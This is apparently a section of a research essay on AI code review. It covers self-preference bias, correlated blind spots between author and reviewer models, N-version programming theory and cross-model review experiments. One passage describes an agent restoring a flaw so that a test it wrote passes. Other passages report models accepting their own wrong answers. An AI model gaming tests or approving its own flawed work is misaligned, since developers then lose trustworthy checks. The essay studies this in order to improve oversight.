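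Later work has cast doubt on how much of the measured preference is real. A model that gets a question wrong often votes for a wrong answer to it, whether that answer is its own or another model's. This looks like self-preference if researchers check only cases where the wrong answer was the model's own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares the two kinds of case, and only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remain statistically significant. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the preference disappeared when the selections were unlabeled and the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict or generous each judge was.

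In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) ran the most direct test of this question for code. They showed each model two solutions to the same short Python exercise, one of them its own, and asked which was better without saying who wrote them. To separate favouritism from a sound opinion about quality, they had other models judge the same pairs.

Only one of the four pairings showed clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Claude's 63% of the time. Claude's solutions had more documentation, and Claude also tended to choose the documented solution when neither was its own. When Barkhordar and Thapa stripped out comments and other documentation and gave the variables neutral names, Claude's preference for its own code disappeared.

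The models could hardly recognise their own code either. When asked whether they had written a given program, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes or no. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never said that it had written the program in 1,668 attempts. When asked to pick their own program from two, most models picked the longer and better documented one. As a result, models that write long programs seemed to recognise their own code, while those that write short ones did worse than chance.

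Self-attribution bias was strongest when the model had really written the code, even though models can't reliably identify their own code. One possible explanation is that code a model has just written is a likely continuation of its own turn, while another model's code in the same place may be much less likely. This difference could affect the rating even if the model couldn't correctly answer a direct question about who wrote the code. No one has tested this explanation, and Khullar and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

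Other results also suggest that models don't favour their own code once it is outside their own turn. Dolcetti and colleagues' null result with four older models is weak evidence for this. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one of the researchers reported that in the neutral format, models were hardly more lenient to their own patches than to other models' patches. A reader questioned that comparison because most reviewers rated GPT-5's patches no better than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which makes it unclear how well the ratings track quality.

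The null result on code is fairly consistent, but the evidence is limited. Typical solutions to Barkhordar and Thapa's exercises were 7 to 20 lines long, and all but one of their main reviewers were small, fast or older models. In work on ordinary text, the most capable model was the best at recognising its own writing. Gardner-Challis and colleagues trained a model to recognise its own code, which it could do even with the comments removed. A current flagship model reviewing a large patch might therefore behave differently.

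### Moving the review to a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the code into a new conversation before asking for a rating. The new conversation can include the transcript of the old one, so the reviewer still has the original request and the files that the agent consulted. The earlier work then appears in a user's message as material to examine, rather than in the model's own turns. However, the transcript also includes the agent's justifications for its code.

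Developers have practical reasons to ask a follow-up question instead of starting a new conversation. A follow-up is easy to add to an agent, and it costs less because the model can reuse its earlier computation rather than process the code again.

It is less certain how much a new conversation improves an actual search for errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a reviewer on 30 pieces of work with five planted errors each, including ten Python programs. The study scored the reviews using F1, which ranges from 0% to 100% and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

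| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1, all work (%) | F1, code only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| Same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The overall difference between a review in a fresh session and a single review in the same session could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The same-session reviewer found slightly more errors but also raised more false alarms. A second review in the same session did significantly worse than a review in a fresh one, so asking an agent to look again in the same conversation is a poor substitute for starting a new session. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeats the comparison with the same data and also finds no significant difference between review in a fresh session and review by a different top model.

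This is a weak test of the remedy. The errors were planted, and self-attribution bias may mainly affect how a model judges mistakes it made while trying to write correct code. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the scoring program matched the wording of both against a Korean list of errors. Song also excluded one of the three same-session runs because its records were unreliable. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been statistically significant.

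Khullar and colleagues tested simple prompts and short conversations, but not agents that work for hours or that replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. Such a summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's original words, or preserve it by including the claim that the code is finished and correct. Sun and colleagues had models review code at the end of real agent sessions, but did not have the same models review the same code in a new conversation. Their recognition rates of 64% to 76% may therefore understate what those models would find in a new conversation, and no published comparison shows by how much.

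## Why might author and reviewer miss the same flaws?

An author and a reviewer miss the same flaws when the cause of the author's mistake also keeps the reviewer from noticing it. Starting a new conversation removes most of the leniency that models show towards code in their own turns, but it doesn't change the model's weights or training data. If a safeguard rarely appeared in that data, the model may leave it out when writing code and not look for it when reviewing, however strict the review.

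A review can draw on knowledge that the model has but didn't use while writing the code, such as the need to salt a stored password, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had enough knowledge to generate useful security warnings for themselves. Each model listed likely vulnerabilities for a task, then wrote the program using that list. The warnings reduced the targeted type of vulnerability by only 1.9% on average, although the reduction for GPT-4o was 12.4%. They helped most when they named the right weakness and explained how it could arise in the task. Smaller models often failed to produce such warnings, and some wrote slightly worse code with their own warnings than without them.

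Missing information has the same effect as missing knowledge: neither author nor reviewer can apply a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Why average miss rates mislead

How much harm this does depends on whether the author's weak spots coincide with the reviewer's. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the author writes a flaw in task *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. The flaw escapes if both happen. If the two events are independent on any given task, the chance of an escape on that task is *a*(*x*) × *m*(*x*). Averaged over all tasks, this gives

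escape rate = E[*a*] E[*m*] + Cov(*a*, *m*).

E[*a*] is the author's average error rate, and E[*m*] is the reviewer's average miss rate. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *m*), is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more on tasks where the author errs more, and negative if the reviewer tends to miss less on them. Anyone who multiplies the two averages assumes the covariance is zero.

Suppose an agent does two kinds of task equally often, permission checks and memory handling, and we can choose between two reviewers.

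| | Permission checks | Memory handling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author writes a flaw | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| Reviewer with the same weakness misses it | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Reviewer with the opposite weakness misses it | 5% | 45% | 25% |

Multiplying the averages predicts that 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, of all changes will contain a flaw that gets past the reviewer. For the reviewer with the same weakness, the true figure is

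(0.38 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.05) / 2 = 8.6%,

so the covariance adds 3.6 percentage points. For the reviewer with the opposite weakness, it is

(0.38 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.45) / 2 = 1.4%.

On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of flaw, both reviewers would catch 75% of the flaws. On the flaws this author actually writes, the first catches 57% and the second 93%, so the first misses six times as many. If neither raises false alarms, about one in ten of the first reviewer's clean reports is wrong, compared with one in sixty for the second.

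Running the first reviewer again in another new session helps less than you would expect from its average miss rate, and it can't catch flaws the reviewer never recognises. If each session independently missed 25% of flaws, only 1.25% of changes would contain a flaw that got past both. In the example, 3.85% do, because nearly all the flaws that survive the first review are the kind the reviewer is bad at finding.

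The formula may still overestimate how well self-review works. It assumes that, within a task, the reviewer is no more likely to miss the flaw the author wrote than any other flaw the author might have written. But a model probably avoids some of the mistakes it recognises easily, so the flaws left in its code would be harder for it to spot than the average flaw for that task.

### A theory from aircraft and railway software

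The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers used two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work isn't enough. They defined a function θ(*x*) as the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers then both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)², and over all inputs they both fail with probability

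E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers had no contact. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

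*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. Every program correctly handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. Each of the other four causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of uses, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first program's failures.

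Eckhardt and Lee's model describes programmers who all work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one team and easy for the other. The variance in difficulty then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, meaning that the teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Self-review lies between these two cases. The same weights write and review the code, but the tasks differ, and an AI model can be good at spotting a mistake that it often makes.

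Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the same mathematics applies to people searching for faults in a single program. They used data from an experiment in which 63 students searched two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Of the students, 27 had learned to check the code by reading it and 36 by running it. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults two people would both miss.

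| Two searches by different people | Missed in program 1 (%) | Missed in program 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| One check and one round of testing | 19.9 | 17.9 |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although the testers were on average slightly worse than the checkers. In program 2, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed, while 81% of checkers missed another that most testers found. The covariance in program 2 was negative, so the mixed pair did better than the 21.7% expected under independence. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but combining the methods still beat repeating either one. By this reasoning, asking the same model for a second review with the same instructions is the least useful way to spend extra effort, unless the alternatives are much weaker.

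### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

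The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred on only about 126 inputs, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

Some of the shared faults came from mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° if that point is at the end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs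 from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove the more random slips, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. The same could happen with an AI agent that runs the project's tests before asking for a review.

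Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the result. They objected that the programmers were students working casually on a small problem and that the programs were tested too little. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on just 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in earlier UCLA work that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their strongest evidence is a NASA-led study they cited, which had one of the critics on its team, used 20 other programs and reached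 the same conclusion. The objection that their programs were too small is stronger, since the programs had at most about a thousand lines, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too.

A second opinion is still useful when some failures are shared. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that voted on the answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups did worse than some individual programs. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in 1,000, we can't conclude that together they will miss only one in a million, because multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at such extreme levels of reliability.

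Rare shared faults also matter more for security than for reliability. One of the geometry faults made a program fail on only 37 of the million random inputs, but an attacker would search for such inputs deliberately and need to find only one.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often give the same wrong answer, even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-rating task. When two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

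After accounting for differences in accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on their wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model's errors about 5 points more often, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. Some of this effect may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer even when the key marks it wrong.

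This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong and records whether they made the same mistake. It differs from the covariance in the escape formula, which depends on how often both models go wrong on the same questions. Both matter for review. A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's will approve a mistake if it makes the same one. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same error.

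Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that captures both kinds of similarity. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is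 the maximum.

When questions have only two options and models give definite answers, the numerator equals twice the covariance between the models' errors. If the percentages in the earlier example were two models' error rates on such questions, the pair with the same weakness would score 0.21 and the pair with opposite weaknesses would score −0.21. A fairly modest score can therefore accompany a large difference in escapes.

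Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

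Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The two teams worked independently, so their agreement is good evidence for the trend among models released up to early 2025. But neither team tested code, and models that make similar errors on exam questions may not overlook the same missing permission check.

Rahman and colleagues studied repeated versions of the same programs and found that a single model's errors on code cluster by task. This clustering makes a large covariance between the author's errors and the reviewer's misses possible, but only if the reviewer's misses fall on the same tasks.

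### Wrong answers that look right in a fresh session

The most direct test of shared ignorance used medical images rather than code. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about images such as X-rays and tissue samples. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

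A model that accepts nearly every answer would also accept most of its own errors, so Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without telling it who had written them. They then estimated how much more readily each model accepted its own errors, adjusting for differences in how often models accept answers in general and how convincing their errors are. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

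The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured can't easily explain this result, because the answer was no longer in the model's own turn and didn't name an author. Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the question again without seeing the first answer. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. So the models mostly accepted their errors because they would have made the same ones again.

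The 71% figure shouldn't be applied to code. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading coding models probably have, and medical images were particularly hard for them. On ordinary images, they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often. Many of their verdicts also depended little on the picture. When Jin and colleagues replaced the picture with a similar one, two-thirds of the mistaken approvals remained. A code reviewer, by contrast, gets all the code as text and can work through what each line does.

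Results on code are much better. Blain and Noiseux's models recognised most of their own flawed programs as flawed in fresh sessions, and Khullar and colleagues' reviewer made so few errors in a new conversation that shared ignorance could not have caused many. The failures that remain probably arise in the same way, because a model that would make the same mistake again has no basis for flagging it. How often this happens with vulnerabilities depends on the model and the kind of flaw.

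Jin and colleagues reduced the problem by asking a narrower question. They had the model produce a rival answer, work out what visible detail would decide between the two, and then look for that detail in a new conversation that mentioned neither answer. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%. The models were still poor judges overall, with an average accuracy of 61% when right and wrong answers counted equally (guessing would give 50%). In code review, the equivalent would be to ask whether any line rejects an oversized *n* rather than whether the program is safe, but the model would still have to know to ask about *n*.

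### Tests that inherit the author's mistake

Agents often write tests along with their code, and the same misunderstanding can shape both. A person reviewing the change may then mistake the passing tests for independent evidence. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. It then writes a test in which a customer logs in and downloads their own invoice, and the test passes. An agent that had thought of testing with someone else's invoice would probably have written the missing check as well.

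In the formula, *m*(*x*) is now the chance that the tests miss the flaw, and the covariance is positive for the same reason as before. A test can also enforce the flaw. If the agent wrongly believes that every logged-in employee is allowed to see all invoices, it may write a test that requires this. The test then fails when someone corrects the code, and an agent that sees the failure may put the flaw back to make the test pass.

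Human programmers and testers also tend to miss the same flaws. In their reply to the UCLA critics, Knight and Leveson argued that if programmers are likely to make a certain error, the people who prepare the test data are likely to make it too. For example, a programmer who forgot that three points on a line form a 180° angle at the middle point would be unlikely to test that case. They cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. This evidence concerns human testers, but the same reasoning applies when an AI agent writes the tests.

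Another way to test a program without working out the right answers by hand is to write it twice and compare the outputs. Cost used to be the main obstacle. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. The comparison exposes a mistake only if the versions disagree. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that versions written by one model will often contain the same vulnerability. Even versions with different vulnerabilities can produce the same output on every ordinary input.

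## Is a different model a better reviewer?

A different model often finds errors that the author model misses, but it isn't reliably the better reviewer. Three experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In one, a different model did about as well as the author model and found partly different errors. In another, using a different model as the reviewer improved one model's programs but made the other's worse. In the third, two models each found more serious bugs in the other's code than in their own. All three experiments measured errors in general, of which vulnerabilities were at most a small part.

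Most AI reviews of agents' pull requests come from the product that wrote the code. Vaughan (2026) describes CodAGE, a dataset of 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents. The same product that wrote them reviewed 208,145, and a different AI product reviewed 45,269. These figures count products, and one product can run several models, so a review by the same product isn't always a model reviewing its own code.

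### Two reviews of the same planted errors

Song reused the 30 pieces of work, containing 150 planted errors, from the earlier comparison of fresh-session and same-session review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30, which consist of ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song added three reviewers from other companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study had ten arrangements with 90 sessions each, for a total of 900.

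No single reviewer clearly beat Opus in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3% compared with 28.6% for Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 24.0%, so switching to a different model did not in itself improve the review.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. In the first run, Opus found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

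56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two fresh reviews by Opus together found 64 errors (42.7%), fewer than the mixed pair, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). But on the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. So the mixed pair may have beaten the two Opus reviews because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

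The two models also shared more misses than expected by chance, even though different companies built the models. Opus missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 94 × 86 / 150, or 54. They shared 65, so the covariance between their misses is positive.

On the ten programs, Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms, with a precision of 35.6% against 46.9%. Song didn't test whether these differences are significant, and ten programs are too few to show which model is the better reviewer. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from the three outside reviewers were claims that a tool or feature in the text didn't exist. Another model trained on older or different data can easily make that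 mistake about a new software library.

The scoring is the weakest part of the experiment. All the texts were in Korean, and a program matched each finding to the planted errors by line number and keywords. It gave credit for naming the right line even if the finding described a different problem, and it counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms. In the first run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English, so matching on Korean keywords may have undercounted its findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. The records of the Opus reviews also lack the model's original output, and Song treats them as unverified. The three Opus runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors with the same instructions. Still, every mixed pair of runs found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of Opus runs (30.0% to 42.7%).

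### When the reviewer rewrites the program

The reviewers in Song's experiment only listed errors, but those in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had to return a program, either the original or a corrected version. The study used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to every problem, and each then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft solution but couldn't run any code.

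| Author of the draft | Draft alone (% correct) | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | After review by GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it repaired 26 programs and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and broke 13. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method for calculating a moving median with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code but not the reverse.

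The table also supports a simpler reading, that the result depends on the reviewer and hardly at all on the author. With Claude as the reviewer, 106 of Claude's drafts and 104 of GPT-5.5's ended up correct. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, 96 of Claude's and 98 of its own did. Each reviewer did slightly better with its own drafts than with the other model's, and no combination beat Claude working alone. A reviewer that must return a whole program can in effect solve the problem again, and the model that is better at contest problems then produces the better final program.

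A second attempt by the same model accounts for much of the gain on GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5's own review raised their score by 12.9 percentage points, and Claude's review raised it by 18.1. The 5.2-point difference amounts to six programs, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. At least one of Claude's repairs also required no insight, because Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the testing program from reading the solution.

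The experiment measured whether programs gave the right answers, not whether they were secure. Its setup also encouraged rewriting, whereas most pull request reviewers leave comments, and a person or the original agent decides what to change.

### Serious bugs in real pull requests

The best evidence in favour of a different model comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) describes an experiment there with 1,000 real pull requests, 500 from Claude Code and 500 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Caridad used developers' reactions and the later history of the code to compile a list of about 1,500 comments on verified bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed every pull request three times, and another model checked which of the known serious bugs they had found.

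The two models found 60.0% and 62.0% of the serious bugs in each other's code, but only 53.7% and 50.5% of those in their own. GPT-5.5 found more of the bugs in Claude's code than Opus did, but fewer of those in Codex's, so the pattern can't be explained by one model simply being the better reviewer.

Caridad's explanation is that models tend to write the kinds of bug they overlook. For example, 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests were cases where the code did less than it should, compared with 24.2% of those in Codex's. GPT-5.5 found 69.0% of the serious bugs of this kind, and Opus found 63.3%.

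The published figures suggest that these differences are much too small to explain the result. Suppose a model's recall depended only on which of Caridad's eight categories a bug belonged to. Weighting each model's recall in each category by the mix of bugs in each set gives an average recall of about 56.1% on the other model's code and 55.5% on its own. The gap between these averages is roughly half a point, while the actual gap was nearly nine points. The estimate is rough because the mix covers all the bugs, while the recall figures cover only the serious ones. But most of the gap must come from differences within the categories or from how the dataset came about.

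The dataset could produce such a gap in two ways. First, agents often check their work before they open a pull request, so the bugs that a model easily finds in its own code may never have reached the list of known bugs. A reviewer running on the same model would then do worse on the bugs that remained. That would be a good reason for a developer to have a different model review the pull request, but it wouldn't mean that the model is unusually bad at finding its own mistakes. Second, the list may favour some reviewers. Caridad doesn't say who wrote the original comments, and Greptile's own reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If Claude had written many of the comments on Codex's code, Claude would have an advantage in finding those bugs again.

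The recall figures have other limitations. GPT-5.5 first posted only one or two comments per review and had very low recall, so Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten. That change affected its reviews of both models' code, so it can't easily explain why each model did better on the other's. But it shows how much recall depends on the instructions. Caridad also gives no false-alarm rate. Authorship is based on labels such as "[codex]" in the title, which identify the product but not always the model version, so some code counted as a model's own may come from an older version.

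Security bugs made up 9.4% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 6.7% of those in Codex's, perhaps 100 to 140 security bugs in all. Opus found 68.4% of the serious ones and GPT-5.5 found 72.4%. Caridad doesn't break these detection rates down by which model wrote the code, so we can't tell whether either model was worse at finding vulnerabilities in its own code. Greptile has since built a feature that detects which agent wrote a pull request and sends the review to a different model.

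### Different, stronger or a second attempt

A cross-model review can beat a self-review for three reasons. The other model may miss different vulnerabilities, it may be better at reviewing code, whoever wrote it, or a second review may help whichever model does it. The three experiments mix these effects to different degrees.

If two models each review both sets of code, we can separate different weak spots from general skill. Let *R*(A, B) be the result when model A reviews code by model B. Then

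cross-model advantage = [*R*(A, B) + *R*(B, A) − *R*(A, A) − *R*(B, B)] / 2.

Each model is the reviewer once among the terms we add and once among those we subtract, and the same is true of each model as the author. A general advantage for one reviewer therefore cancels out, and so does a general difference in how hard an author's errors are to find. For Greptile's data, the cross-model advantage is

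(60.0 + 62.0 − 53.7 − 50.5) / 2 = 8.9 percentage points.

For Xiang and colleagues' data, it is

(89.7 + 82.8 − 91.4 − 84.5) / 2 = −1.7 points,

which is two programs out of 116 and effectively zero. The two results can both be right. Greptile counted the bugs that a reviewer named, while Xiang and colleagues counted correct programs at the end, and a reviewer can notice more errors in an unfamiliar program and still break it while rewriting it. Song's experiment had only one author, so this calculation isn't possible there.

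Some models' errors are much harder for a reviewer to spot than others'. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. As a reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors weren't harder to spot just because it failed on harder problems.

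Zhou and colleagues think weak models' mistakes are easier to spot because their wrong answers often contradict themselves or include an obvious slip. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the rest of the answer is consistent with the mistake. A separate model that counted surface errors found fewer in stronger models' answers. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the reviewer in the example, so a shared weakness may explain some of the drop, but nearly all the reviewers showed the same pattern. The models are older, and the tests didn't include code. If the pattern also holds for code, a model's recall on its own code could fall as the model improves, even with no increase in leniency or blindness, and a weaker outside reviewer would do worse still.

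It is also hard to predict which model will be the stronger reviewer. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and, separately, on 50 real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 29.3% of the planted bugs, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 24.8% at about three times the cost. On the pull requests, Haiku found 41.2% of the bugs and Sonnet found 22.1%. Haiku reported more problems, but a larger share of Sonnet's reports were correct (55.8% against 48.6%). So part of the difference is in how readily each model reports a doubtful finding, which a developer can change through the instructions, as Caridad did with GPT-5.5.

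All five models that Kumar and colleagues tested found about 70% of the security bugs. There were only 34 security samples, probably mostly planted textbook mistakes such as unsafe database queries. The choice of model apparently makes little difference for such flaws. On the 50 real pull requests, the best F1 was only 0.066, compared with 0.847 on the planted bugs. The labels for the real bugs came automatically from the code that developers later changed, which may explain part of the drop, but the drop is still a reason not to trust results from planted bugs alone. The work was part of VibeOps, another company with an AI review product.

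The third reason, a second attempt, matters because the same model can give very different reviews of the same code. In a test described on DZone, a model reviewed the same application three times with the same instructions and reported 3, 6 and 11 vulnerabilities, with different findings each time. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and PentesterLab (2026) concludes from that test that variation between runs can help, because one run may follow a path that another didn't. A fair test of a second model therefore compares it with a second review by the first model. In that comparison, Song's mixed pair did better than two reviews by Opus but not clearly better than two by GPT-5.4.

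### Three lists with one finding in common

In November 2026, several news sites reported that three leading models had searched the same code for vulnerabilities and found almost no flaws in common (e.g. Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The story comes from an 18 November press release by Echo, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reprints the release in full.

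Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. The models reported 446 possible flaws. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

These numbers look like proof that the models have different blind spots, but a single unreliable reviewer could produce them too. Suppose we run one model three times, and each run has an independent probability *p* of finding any given flaw. The share of the discovered flaws that only one run finds is

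3*p*(1 − *p*)² / [1 − (1 − *p*)³].

With *p* = 0.17, 82% of findings turn up in only one run, 17% in two and 1% in all three. Of 121 findings, that makes about 99, 20 and 1, almost exactly what Echo reported. In practice, repeated runs of one model would overlap more, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Echo would have had to measure that overlap to show that changing the model made a difference, but each model ran only once per project (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*).

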